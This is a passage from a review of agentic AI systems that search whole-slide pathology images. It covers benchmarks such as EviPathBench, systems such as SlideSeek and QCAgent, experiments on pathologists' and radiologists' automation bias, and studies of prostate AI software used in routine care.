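*EviPathBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), first released as PathAgentBench, tests searching for evidence separately from reasoning. Ten pathologists marked 17,135 diagnostic paths on 1,822 slides from the TCGA archive. Each path has three nested boxes, at 2.5, 10 and 40 times magnification, with a written finding for each box and a summary diagnosis. One pathologist marked each slide, and a supervisor reviewed the work. All ten also marked a shared set of 50 slides, and most found the main paths, but the researchers did not calculate an agreement statistic.

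The team tested 19 vision-language models and one text-only model, although not every model did every task. Three tasks supplied the evidence and gave four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%:

| Task | Best model | Pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the description that fits an image | 63.5% | 93.6% |
| Choose the image that fits a description | 67.7% | 92.3% |
| Combine written findings from three magnifications into a diagnosis or a detail of one | 93.4% | 96.6% |

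The 93% mostly reflects how well a model can match a pathologist's description to a diagnosis from a short list. The models received no images in that task, only sentences that pathologists had written, and the text-only model scored 90.5%. InternVL2.5-8B, one of the best models, reached 90.9% on a subset of questions when it had only the finding from the middle magnification. Liao and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of open-ended diagnostic skill.

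The search test used 190 private breast cancer slides on which pathologists had outlined the tumour. A model scored each large tile of a slide for signs of tumour, and the software kept up to six. It then divided those into smaller tiles and kept up to three from each, and did the same again at high magnification, keeping up to two from each. The hit rate is the share of all tumour tiles that the search kept. For Gemini-3-Flash, the best model, it fell from 0.522 at low magnification to 0.185 at the middle level and 0.020 at high magnification.

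Most of that fall comes from the design of the test. The software could keep at most 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 high-magnification tiles, and a large breast tumour covers far more. On a subset of 45 slides, a perfect scorer that already knew the tumour outlines reached only 3.0% at high magnification, while Gemini reached 2.2% and random choice 0.9%. Gemini therefore found about three quarters of what the procedure allowed. This comparison may be imperfect because, under another setting, Gemini's low-magnification rate is higher than the perfect scorer's, which should be impossible on the same slides. A pathologist doesn't need every tumour tile to diagnose a cancer, but does need to see enough of the tumour to grade it.

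A test by Liao and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the models search badly. They gave the models a written description of a finding and tools for enlarging parts of the slide, then asked for the finding's location. Each answer's score was the overlap between the model's box and the pathologist's, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. No model averaged above 0.09 at any magnification. At the two higher magnifications, the software supplied an enclosing box, and choosing its centre scored 0.25 and 0.28. GPT-5.2's score at low magnification fell from 0.086 to 0.006 when the researchers doubled its allowance from 10 looks to 20.

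Some of those misses may have been reasonable answers, because a finding such as "enlarged dark nuclei" can appear in many parts of a tumour, and a model that chose a suitable but unmarked region would score zero. But that would not explain why the centre of the box did three to four times better than the models.

### General models on whole slides in late 2026

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash date from December 2025. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *JevNavAgent*, tested whether two newer models, GPT-6.1-Terra and GPT-6.1-Sol, could tell from lymph node slides if a woman's breast cancer had spread to the node. Each model could take up to 12 looks, and 49 of the 129 test slides contained cancer. The researchers compared both models with JevNavAgent, their own much smaller model trained for this kind of search.

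The table converts their percentages into numbers of slides. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a positive answer, which is the share of cancer slides called positive divided by the share of normal slides called positive.

| Model | Cancer slides called positive | Normal slides called negative | Likelihood ratio of a positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 36 of 49 | 22 of 80 | 1.0 |
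| GPT-6.1-Sol | 25 of 49 | 39 of 80 | 1.0 |
| JevNavAgent (setting with the highest accuracy) | 15 of 49 | 75 of 80 | 4.9 |

A positive answer from either GPT model was not evidence that the node contained cancer. Both models did better on a smaller set of 46 slides, where the positive likelihood ratio was 2.0, but they still called 11 of the 23 normal nodes positive. JevNavAgent's answers were informative, but it missed 34 of the 49 cancers. Its overall accuracy was 70%, compared with 62% for calling every slide negative, but a hospital could not use a screening tool that misses so many cancers.

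Wu and colleagues trace the false alarms to how the GPT models searched. They settled on one starting region and stopped after about three or four looks. One confirmed area of cancer is enough to call a slide positive, but calling it negative means ruling out cancer everywhere. The number of looks this takes can be surprisingly large. Small metastases often occupy less than 0.5% of the tissue. If an agent looked at random, the chance of missing a deposit of that size after n looks would be

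P(miss) = (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

The chance of missing the deposit is 94% after 12 looks and falls to 5% after about 600. A low-magnification view can direct the search and greatly reduce the number of looks needed, but the smallest deposits may not be visible at that magnification.

JevNavAgent stops when it rates the evidence as sufficient. In one version of the test, it averaged 10.3 looks on cancer slides and 11.8 on normal ones, out of a maximum of 12. It reached a tumour at high magnification in only 12 of the 49 cancer slides. An earlier version also often failed to recognise the tumours it reached, stopping on them in only 5 of 11 slides. Further training with rewards for stopping in the right place raised this to 11 of 12.

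Wu and colleagues also gave the models 351 multiple-choice questions about breast cancer slides. GPT-6.1-Sol answered 49.9% correctly, and JevNavAgent answered 50.4% correctly after its search. A control that chose regions at random and answered with a model of JevNavAgent's size scored 48.4%, seven fewer correct answers than JevNavAgent. The low-magnification overview alone gave 39.9%. Closer views clearly helped, but which views the agent chose made little difference, probably because most of the questions concern tumours that fill much of the slide.

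These results do not cover Claude or Gemini, and they depend on the tools that Wu and colleagues supplied. An agent allowed to examine more of each slide might do better. SlideSeek, for instance, used older general models and examined far more of each slide.

### Dividing the work between models

The systems that attempt the whole sequence split it between planning, looking, describing and checking.

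| System | Planning | Looking | Describing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlideSeek | A supervising model (o1) sets hypotheses and tasks | Several GPT-4o agents enlarge regions | PathChat+, a pathology model | The supervisor reviews the findings and asks for more or stops |
| PathFinder | A classifier separates benign slides from risky ones | An image network chooses patches | A pathology model describes each patch | No separate check |
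| PathReasoning | GPT-4o chooses the next location | Software enlarges it | GPT-4o | GPT-4o judges whether it has seen enough |
| QCAgent | Qwen3-VL lists what the report lacks | A search tool finds patches that match each missing item | Patho-R1, a pathology model | Qwen3-VL audits the revised report |

SlideSeek comes closest to following the order in which a pathologist works. Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-based diagnostic reasoning with multi-agent copilot for human pathology*, gave its supervisor agent a small overview of the slide, the tissue site and the patient's sex. The supervisor forms hypotheses, sends other agents to examine specific coordinates, and revises the hypotheses based on their findings. Once it judges the evidence sufficient, it sends at most ten regions to PathChat+, which gives a main diagnosis and two alternatives. Another agent then writes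 a report that links the microscopic findings to those regions.

The test set had 150 tumour slides with 52 diagnoses. SlideSeek's main diagnosis was right in 80.0% of cases, and the right answer was among its three diagnoses in 92.0%. PathChat+ alone scored 80.0% and 93.3% when given tumour regions picked by a classifier and human reviewers. SlideSeek's agents therefore found regions about as useful as those, which is the best evidence so far that a system can search a slide without help.

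Every slide in the SlideSeek test contained a tumour, so the test could not reveal false alarms on normal tissue, which were GPT-6.1's main failing on lymph nodes. It also included no inflammatory disease, on which HistoGPT did badly. SlideSeek examined an average of 47 regions per slide, about 12 of them at high power. Covering all the tissue at 20 times magnification would have taken about 1,020 regions. Examining so few regions can be enough to diagnose a large tumour, but it can miss a small second one.

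SlideSeek also reported its confidence, and it was right more often in the 127 cases where it expressed high confidence (82.7%) than in the other 23 (65.2%). However, these percentages imply that 22 of its 30 wrong diagnoses came with high confidence, so a pathologist who checked only the uncertain cases would have missed most of the errors.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the explorer agents, which examine the slides, matter a lot, because accuracy fell by 11.3 points in a version with weaker explorers. But that version also had a weaker supervisor. Replacing the supervisor alone lowered accuracy by 8.0 points, so the weaker explorers account for only the remaining 3.3. With 150 slides, neither figure is precise.

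### Learning where pathologists look

*PathFinder* (Ghezloo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2025) handles only pigmented skin lesions. Ghezloo and colleagues first had a language model choose which patches of the slide to examine, but it kept selecting those near the centre, whatever the slide showed. They replaced it with an image network trained on records of where pathologists had looked. This network uses the descriptions written so far, so a finding in one patch can change which patch it selects next. A language model then reads the descriptions and chooses one of four classes, from mildly abnormal moles to advanced melanoma.

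PathFinder, an AI system, was right on 74% of slides from the mole study by Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, compared with 66% for the best earlier model and 65% for the average pathologist. The comparison with pathologists favours PathFinder because it had trained on the expert panel's labels, while the pathologists used their own boundaries between diagnoses.

The supplement to *PathFinder* gives reasons for caution about the search. On melanoma slides from TCGA, the system reached 54% accuracy when it processed every patch and 50% when it chose patches, while the best rival reached 52%. The first step is also risky because no later step examines a slide that the classifier wrongly labels benign. The classifier was right for 91% of slides overall but did much worse on the benign class, with an F1 score of 0.57 out of 1. This score combines the share of benign labels that were correct with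 the share of benign slides that the classifier found.

*PathReasoning* (Zhang, Xu and Wang, 2025) describes a system that needs no training on viewing records. GPT-4o sees an overview of the slide and, in each of the first three rounds, chooses from 20 random locations. After that it can propose any coordinates. It gives a short reason for each choice, examines the enlarged region, and decides whether to continue, for up to ten rounds. The researchers tested the system on 13 groups of cancers and gave it the possible subtypes with a description of each. On average, its accuracy was 17.9 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4o choosing one region from the overview. Accuracy rose with more rounds but levelled off at about ten.

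The gain shows that looking at the slide again helps, but the task was narrow. The system only had to choose among two to four named cancers, so it never had to notice that the slide showed something else. One of the choices was between colon and rectal cancer, which look alike under the microscope and which pathologists normally tell apart using the request form.

Zhang, Xu and Wang also had the system write reports. GPT-4o compared these with the originals and scored them about half a point higher out of 10 than reports from the simpler methods, but this is weak evidence because GPT-4o also did the writing. The researchers acknowledge that one to five regions may be too few for diffuse disease, and that the search may revisit similar areas or miss unusual ones.

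*CPathAgent* (2025) describes one of the few tests in which pathologists judged how the AI searched. They rated the system's routes and reasoning on 40 regions, with up to eight attempts for each. The score counts a region as a success if any of the first k attempts is satisfactory, though in practice someone would still have to identify that attempt. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of satisfying the pathologist, at least one of eight would do so 99.6% of the time.

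### Searching for what the report lacks

*QCAgent* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) checks a finished draft against a list of items that a stomach cancer report should contain. If the draft doesn't mention whether cancer has entered blood or lymph vessels, for example, the system writes a search query, retrieves the three patches that best match it, has Patho-R1 describe them, and revises the draft. It repeats this up to three times. Its instructions forbid invented data, and it must log items it cannot verify as needing more information.

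On public stomach cancer slides, the share of important fields that the report covered rose from 32.1% in the first draft to 63.4%. On 524 slides from China, it rose from 19.1% to 48.6%. But the first drafts were weak. Three published examples describe stomach cancers as tumours of the colon, ovary or lung. QCAgent could correct the organ from information about the dataset, without looking at the slide.

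Field coverage also doesn't measure whether the fields are filled in correctly. When Wang, Ba and colleagues removed Patho-R1, the component that describes the retrieved patches, field coverage rose from 66.9% to 73.1% on a sample of 100 slides. Because coverage rose without the system's main source of visual evidence, it is a poor measure of whether statements rest on that evidence. The researchers still call removing Patho-R1 the most harmful change, because most of the word-overlap scores fell.

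Patho-R1 may have been a poor source of evidence anyway. In EviPathBench it matched images to descriptions correctly only 20.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Scores below chance can come from answers in the wrong format as well as from poor reading of the image, but either problem is a concern in a component that supplies evidence.

In one printed example, QCAgent usefully lists the tumour's size, margins and stage as undetermined. In another, it states that the margins at both ends of the specimen are free of tumour. The original description does not mention margins, and a single slide from the body of the stomach is unlikely to show both ends.

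Retrieving only the closest matches also makes it hard to show that a finding is absent. A search for "invasion of lymph vessels" always returns three patches, even if the slide contains no invasion. The finding is well supported if one of them clearly shows it, but if none does, the system has checked only three patches out of thousands and cannot justify writing "no lymphovascular invasion".

### Linking a statement to the tissue

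A pathologist can check a generated sentence quickly if it cites the slide region that supports it. Of these four systems, SlideSeek does this most fully, since its reports cite specific regions for the findings. In PathFinder, each description belongs to one patch, but the diagnosis is based on a set of descriptions. PathReasoning gives a reason for each region it visits without linking every sentence of the report to a region. QCAgent stores the coordinates of the patches it retrieves, but its reports do not cite them.

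A link between a sentence and a slide region can fail because the region comes from the wrong place or because it does not support the sentence. *Can an Agent Trust Its Own Zoom?* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem. A software error in converting coordinates could show an agent an enlarged view of a different part of the slide, or of another slide. The agent might then describe that view accurately but attach the description to the wrong tissue.

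Their checker, ZoomTrace, ignores the claimed location at first. It shrinks the enlarged view to the scale of the overview, finds the ten most similar places, and compares the detail in each. It then calculates how clearly the best match stands out:

reliability = 1 − (score of the best match elsewhere ÷ score of the best match)

If the best place scores 0.8 and a separate place scores 0.6, reliability is 0.25. If the separate place scores 0.2, reliability is 0.75. ZoomTrace compares its own answer with the claimed location only when reliability is high enough, and otherwise it makes no decision.

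Wang, Song and colleagues tested ZoomTrace on 503,320 pairs of views and claimed locations, seven eighths of them deliberately wrong. It gave a verdict on 34% of the pairs, and those verdicts were right about 98.5% of the time, averaged over true and false claims. It wrongly confirmed at most 0.3% of views taken from outside the overview. It did worse when the claimed location was only slightly off, confirming 6% of those wrong locations. An error that small might not matter in a report, or it might link a statement about invasion to the normal tissue beside the tumour instead of the tumour's edge.

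Even when the linked region is confirmed as the right location, someone still has to judge whether the tissue there shows what the text describes. *PathoArgus* (2026), a benchmark on whole slides and cases with several slides, likewise treats finding useful tissue and making a prediction based on it as separate problems. Little published evidence addresses whether the descriptions match the tissue. Chen and colleagues print a pathologist's favourable comments on two SlideSeek cases. Ghezloo and colleagues had two pathologists choose the best of three descriptions for regions from 25 slides, but the chosen description could still be wrong.

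Some systems link to textbooks instead of the slide. *Patho-AgenticRAG* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches textbook pages for matching text and images. A textbook can support the claim that Paget disease stains for CK7, but not that a particular patient's cells did.

### What a system would need

An AI system that gathers evidence without a fixed list of what to report needs at least six abilities, some of which researchers have only partly tested.

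| Requirement | Why it matters | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the slide | A small tumour may lie outside the regions examined | Tested, with poor results: JevNavAgent reached a tumour in 12 of 49 cancer slides |
| Recorded negative findings | "No invasion" is useful only with a record of where the system looked | Tested for whole slides, where GPT-6.1 often called normal nodes positive; the systems above do not record the area behind each negative statement |
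| Links from statement to region | A reader can check the claim | Location tested by Wang, Song and colleagues; support for the claim shown mainly by examples |
| Freedom to report the unexpected | The slide may show a disease that nobody suspected | Partly tested: SlideSeek could name any diagnosis, but every slide had a tumour |
| A rule for stopping | Too few looks miss disease, and too many waste time | Tested on lymph nodes and in PathReasoning |
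| Ability to report that the slide is insufficient | Some diagnoses need more tissue or another test | QCAgent logs missing items, but its developers did not test whether it does so at the right time |

The requirement to report unexpected findings can conflict with efficient searching. An agent that looks only for evidence about carcinoma in situ will finish the forearm biopsy quickly and may never zoom in on a small basal cell carcinoma at the other end of the specimen. A system could reserve part of its search for areas unrelated to its current hypotheses, or first run a detector for unusual tissue like the one Dippel and colleagues built. Researchers could test this with slides that contain a second lesion and count how often the agent mentions it unprompted.

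A test of whether a system can recognise an insufficient slide must include insufficient slides, which benchmarks tend to lack. REG 2025 excluded equivocal cases, and the slides used to test SlideSeek all had an assigned tumour diagnosis. A fair test would include poorly preserved biopsies, specimens too shallow to show invasion, and lesions that need an additional stain. It would also penalise a system for declining to answer on clear cases, because otherwise a system that always asked for more tissue would get a perfect score.

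None of the four systems can order a stain or ask for clinical history. SlideSeek received the site and sex at the start, PathReasoning received the organ, and QCAgent can only log that administrative information is missing. In the forearm example, these systems could reach the 9% chance of melanoma but could not order the stain that lowers it to 0.2%. SlideSeek's list of alternative diagnoses could help a pathologist choose the stain, but the pathologist would still have to order it.

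Researchers could fairly easily test history-taking by withholding the request form and revealing each item only when the system asked for it. Suitable cases might resemble those in Lall and Haroon's audit whose diagnoses changed after discussion with dermatologists.

Stain selection is harder to test, because a hospital archive contains results only for the stains that pathologists ordered. If a system asked for CK7 on a biopsy that was never stained for it, there would be no result to give. Scoring only the requests that match the original pathologist's would reward imitation and penalise better choices. Researchers could avoid this by cutting new sections from stored tissue blocks and applying the same panel of stains to every case. They could then score both the diagnosis and the number of stains the system used to reach it.

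## Pathologists at work with AI output

Because the systems that search slides cannot gather all the evidence themselves, a pathologist would still have to complete and sign the report. This makes AI text safe only if the pathologist notices its errors, which is uncertain because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A pathologist may repeat a false statement from the software, or overlook a cancer because the software did not flag it. Researchers can measure automation bias by having the same people judge the same cases with and without AI, then examining the cases in which the AI was wrong.

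### When the AI is wrong

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants judged 20 image patches without AI and, two weeks later, again with predictions from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the patches.

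With the AI's help, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the clinical decision depends on whether a sample passes a threshold, which the researchers set at 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. Participants followed the AI across this threshold to the wrong side slightly more often (38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or 7%) than to the correct side (29).

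The 7% is hard to interpret. The 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among the rest must be higher. But some participants would have changed their minds on a second look anyway, as pathologists often did when they re-read moles, and no group repeated the task without AI. The images came from public datasets and nobody's care depended on the estimates, although The Pathologist, a trade magazine, quotes a report that describes the 7% as "real patients receiving wrong answers".

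The countdown did not make these reversals more common, with 19 in 280 estimates either way, but it made them worse. Their average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues also modelled how participants combined their own first estimate with the AI's prediction:

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

If the AI's prediction is 20 points lower, the final estimate drops by about 9 points, enough to take a sample from 30% to 21% and rule out the test. With a countdown running, the weight participants gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a pathologist's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is a poor safeguard.

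A study of the larynx is closer to the forearm biopsy, because pathologists there also place squamous cells on a scale that runs through dysplasia to carcinoma. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight French pathologists read 115 biopsies with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The software displayed a diagnosis, a confidence score and a heatmap of the regions behind its prediction. The pathologists recognised 88.8% of invasive carcinomas with AI and 82.7% without it, or about 35 misses instead of 54 across 312 readings of carcinomas.

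The AI missed six of the 39 carcinomas. The eight pathologists also missed the cancer in 19 of their 48 readings of those six slides, so they caught the AI's mistake about 60% of the time. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had recognised the carcinoma without AI. The software had marked all six predictions as low-confidence, and the participants had received a tutorial and a written guide. Less experienced pathologists still followed some of the worst predictions, which called an invasive cancer low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. The specialists' mistakes on these slides were milder, though six slides provide little evidence about the effect of experience. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions but have not tested one.

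In the largest of these experiments, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung tissue cases with and without a model called PulmoFoundation. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis was the same wrong answer.

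Guo and colleagues point out that the pathologists had already been wrong without AI in 81 of the 93, which leaves 12 new errors, or 0.2% of all readings. The 0.2% understates the risk because it counts all readings, and the AI can overturn a correct diagnosis only when the AI is wrong and the pathologist would have been right. That was the case in at most 39 of the 120 readings (the 12 new errors, the 26 readings that ended correctly and one other). The AI therefore overturned at least 31% of the correct diagnoses it could have overturned (12 of 39).

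The predictions were right in 97.7% of readings, but the pathologists who saw them were right in only 91.7%, so they must have rejected correct predictions much more often than they accepted wrong ones. The model alone would have been more accurate on these tasks, which is the best evidence in these experiments against requiring a human check. But each task offered only a few possible answers, unlike a written description, and the model was less reliable elsewhere. When it was tested on consecutive patients, it wrongly predicted spread to the lymph nodes in 95 of the 300 patients whose nodes were clear.

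Radiologists have been tested with much less accurate advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Hospitals would not tolerate an error rate anywhere near 30%, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to practice, but the experiment shows that experience did not remove the effect.

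Readers seem to find an AI's false all-clear particularly hard to reject. In a pilot study from Nottingham, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points when the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was clear. Eye-tracking also recorded lower fixation rates, which suggests that readers searched less. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a related pattern among 51 participants who labelled medical images. Doubtful labels had inflated the measured rate of over-reliance, which fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when the researchers removed ambiguous images. After they also corrected the labels against an independent standard, in every remaining case the participant had accepted the AI's failure to detect real disease. The equivalent in a pathology draft is an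 incorrect sentence such as "no invasion of the dermis".

### Drafts in working radiology departments

In the pathology experiments the AI supplied a number or a diagnosis, but radiologists already edit whole generated reports. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes live use of a model at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, from November 2023 to April 2024. The model wrote a draft within seconds of each X-ray, using the image, an earlier image and the reason for the examination. The radiologist could open the draft in the usual reporting software, edit it and sign it.

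The researchers compared 11,980 reports that began as drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they first used the model. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Huang and colleagues estimate that the same work would have taken 67 radiologist shifts instead of 79. A matched group of radiologists who did not use the model showed no change over the period. Drafts for parts of the body other than the chest needed much heavier editing but appeared to save a similar amount of time.

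Colleagues then reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists added corrections to 16 of the earlier reports and 17 of the AI-assisted ones. These results are reassuring about common errors but provide little evidence about rare ones. With so few corrections, the data are compatible with a correction rate anywhere from about half to twice the earlier one, and a report is corrected only when someone notices the mistake.

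The study was also not randomised. Radiologists chose when to open a draft, so they may have done so more often for straightforward images. The researchers did not track patients' outcomes or check the signed reports against a better test, such as the same-day CT scans that Lim and colleagues used.

In the study, 33 of 97,651 radiographs showed an unexpected collapsed lung that led radiologists to call the clinical team and met the study's criteria for urgency. Software that read the drafts flagged 24 of them. For almost all of the other nine, the radiologist described a small or uncertain collapse, while the draft stated that there was no significant one. If the drafts had gone directly into the reports, the patients' doctors in those cases would have read that there was no significant collapse.

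Later work adds some support, mostly from less demanding tests:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* | Junior radiologists with and without drafts; a senior radiologist finalised every report | Average quality score 4.36 with drafts, 4.12 without |
| *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting with Lines and Tubes* (2025) | Unedited AI reports and radiologists' reports, rated by radiologists | Sentence errors in 12.3% of AI reports and 11.0% of human ones |
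| *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) | Reported time to interpret a CT scan and write the report | 26 minutes without AI, 13 minutes with it |

The CT result is the most striking, but it is based on reported times, and the researchers state that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation. Halving the time helps only if radiologists still find what they would have found in 26 minutes.

AI drafts do not always save time either. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes doctors who reviewed AI drafts of 24 reports on how well patients were following long-term treatment. The doctors changed only about 8% of the text but did not report saving significant time, because they were responsible for the content and had to verify all of it. The researchers call this an accountability paradox. The study was small, and it relied on the doctors' opinions about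 time saved rather than on measured times.

### From X-rays to slides

The radiology results carry over best to easy pathology cases, where writing takes longer than looking. Suppose a pathologist recognises a basal cell carcinoma in 20 seconds and dictates the report in 60. If a draft cuts the 60 seconds to 20, the case takes half as long. In a difficult case that needs ten minutes at the microscope and one minute of dictation, saving the same 40 seconds shortens the work by 6%. These figures are invented, but Tran and colleagues describe the same pattern.

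Checking a draft against a slide is harder than checking one against an X-ray. A radiologist can check a statement about a collapsed lung by looking at one or two images. To check "no invasion of the dermis" on the forearm biopsy, a pathologist has to follow the lower edge of the epidermis across every slice at high enough magnification, which takes as long with a draft as without one. If pathologists did this part much faster with drafts, that would be a reason to suspect they were looking less carefully.

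The models differ too. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on their own hospitals' reports and gave it the reason for the examination and an earlier image. Most of the pathology models described so far received only the slide, and they made serious errors on inflammatory disease and melanoma. Pathologists would have to correct more, which would reduce the time saved. The Northwestern result is therefore evidence that drafting can work within a hospital's normal routine, but the 15.5% is not a reliable estimate for pathology.

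### Prostate software that fills in fields

The best-documented AI tools in routine pathology analyse prostate biopsies, which usually consist of many thin cores of tissue. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* states that international guidelines ask pathologists to report, for every core, the length of the tumour, the percentage of tissue it occupies, any invasion along nerves and the share of the more aggressive Gleason pattern 4. This repetitive measurement suits software, and Paige (US), Ibex (Israel) and Aiforia (Finland) sell tools for it. The tools mark suspicious areas and suggest values such as a grade, but they do not write free-text descriptions of the tissue.

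*Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (Deman, Broeckx and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hospital laboratory in Antwerp connected Ibex's Galen Prostate to its reporting system. The software partly fills in a form with fixed fields, which serves as a draft for sign-out. The pathologist reviews the slide with the AI's heatmap, corrects the form and validates it. The values pass into the laboratory's report and the patient's record only after validation.

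Before routine use, the laboratory tested the software on 20 cases, and every result matched the earlier diagnosis. Twenty cases without an error are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. Deman and colleagues argue that the remaining risk is limited because the pathologist always sees the unaltered slide. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the AI's markings do not influence what the pathologist sees, and the experiments on automation bias contradict that assumption.

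After three months of adaptation, cases averaged 2.13 extra stains, compared with 2.89 in the same months of the previous year. The time from assigning a case to the first validated report fell by about nine hours, from 2.09 to 1.71 days, although it had risen by about seven hours during the adaptation period. Staffing differed between the two years, and the researchers did not measure whether diagnoses became more accurate.

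Turnaround time also includes waiting, so a shorter turnaround does not mean that the pathologist spent less time on the case. The ISRCTN registration of a British study of Paige's software, *Driving improvements for prostate biopsy patients using Paige Prostate AI software*, lists a Paige employee as scientific contact and states that earlier research showed the software to improve accuracy and save pathologists' time. Deman and colleagues, who declare no conflicts of interest, cite CONFIDENT P, a later prospective trial of Paige's tool that could not confirm the reduction in hands-on time seen in controlled studies.

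### The ARTICULATE PRO study

The British study, ARTICULATE PRO, provides the most detailed evidence from routine care. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, introduced Paige's software at three specialist National Health Service hospitals and used it on 1,049 of 1,613 cases. The hospitals ran the study, although some co-authors worked for Paige. Pathologists first worked without AI. Then, for 386 cases at two hospitals, they completed and locked their own reports before seeing the AI's output. In the last phase, they could consult the AI at any time.

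The locked reports show what the AI changed. In 21 of the 386 cases (5.4%), the final report differed from the one the pathologist had intended to sign. Nineteen changes were to the grade group, which runs from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. The other two changed a benign diagnosis, one to low-grade cancer and the other to a suspicious finding that needed follow-up. Five of the 21 changes could have affected the patient's treatment options.

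Under the study's rules, disagreements between the AI and the first pathologist sent 142 of the 386 cases to a second pathologist, who knew the first one's opinion. The study had no comparison group that received a second human opinion without AI, so it is unclear how much the AI contributed to the changes. The final grade matched the AI's in only nine of the 19 cases where the grade changed. In most of the other ten, the AI prompted a second look that ended in a grade neither it nor the first pathologist had given. Had the AI's grades gone straight into the reports, those ten patients would have received a grade that the pathologists rejected.

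The effects on the laboratory's work varied:

| Hospital | Cases needing extra stains, without AI | With AI available throughout | Change in average turnaround time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9% | 24.1% | 30.1 hours shorter |
| B | 25.7% | 14.0% | 6.4 hours longer (not significant) |
| C | 40.0% | 20.7% | 28.9 hours shorter (not significant) |

Using fewer stains saves money and time if the omitted stains were unnecessary. Oxford University Hospitals, the trust that runs one of the sites, stated that patients at some centres could receive results a day sooner, but the improvement was statistically significant at only one hospital. The headline of the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) is broader than its text, which refers to safe deployment in the health service's computer systems. Browning and colleagues did not design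 the study to measure long-term outcomes such as the spread of cancer or deaths from it.

The eight pathologists who replied to the survey at the end ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function. Over-reliance could also do the most harm there. When pathologists locked their reports first, 11 of the 54 cases that the AI had called clear (20%) turned out to have a suspicious finding or, in two cases, cancer. When the AI was available throughout, only 6 of 120 such cases did (5%). Browning and colleagues think that pathologists may have looked more carefully, or overthought cases, when they knew that the AI would check them afterwards. But in both phases the AI was judged against the final report, which it may have influenced. If the AI and the pathologist missed the same cancer, the AI's result would count as correct.

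One case shows how the software can change a pathologist's behaviour before it displays anything. The pathologist noticed a tiny abnormal area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. Because the AI's reading was still to come, the pathologist locked a benign report, expecting the software to flag the area if it needed a stain. The software flagged it, and the area was a low-grade cancer. Without that flag, the pathologist might not have ordered a stain, even though the same doubt would normally have led to one.

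### What pathologists expect

All eight ARTICULATE PRO respondents said they would use the software if it were available. Three worried that it might influence their grading, and three did not. The respondents were experienced volunteers with an interest in AI, so their enthusiasm may not be typical.

A larger survey, Wang and Qiao's *Chinese Pathologists' Adoption of Large Language Models* (2026), questioned 339 certified pathologists in mainland China. Of these, 248 had heard of large language models and 64 (19% of all respondents) had used one. Users rated clinical applications, such as analysing patient data and organising a medical history, more cautiously than non-users did, though the difference was only borderline significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Experience with the models' errors may lower expectations, but a survey at a single point in time cannot separate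 that effect from other differences between the groups.

Pathologists who worked more than 43 hours a week were more willing to use the models. Those who would benefit most from a draft may therefore have the least time to check it. In the tumour cell experiment, time pressure made participants rely more on the AI.

### Checking a draft or writing the report

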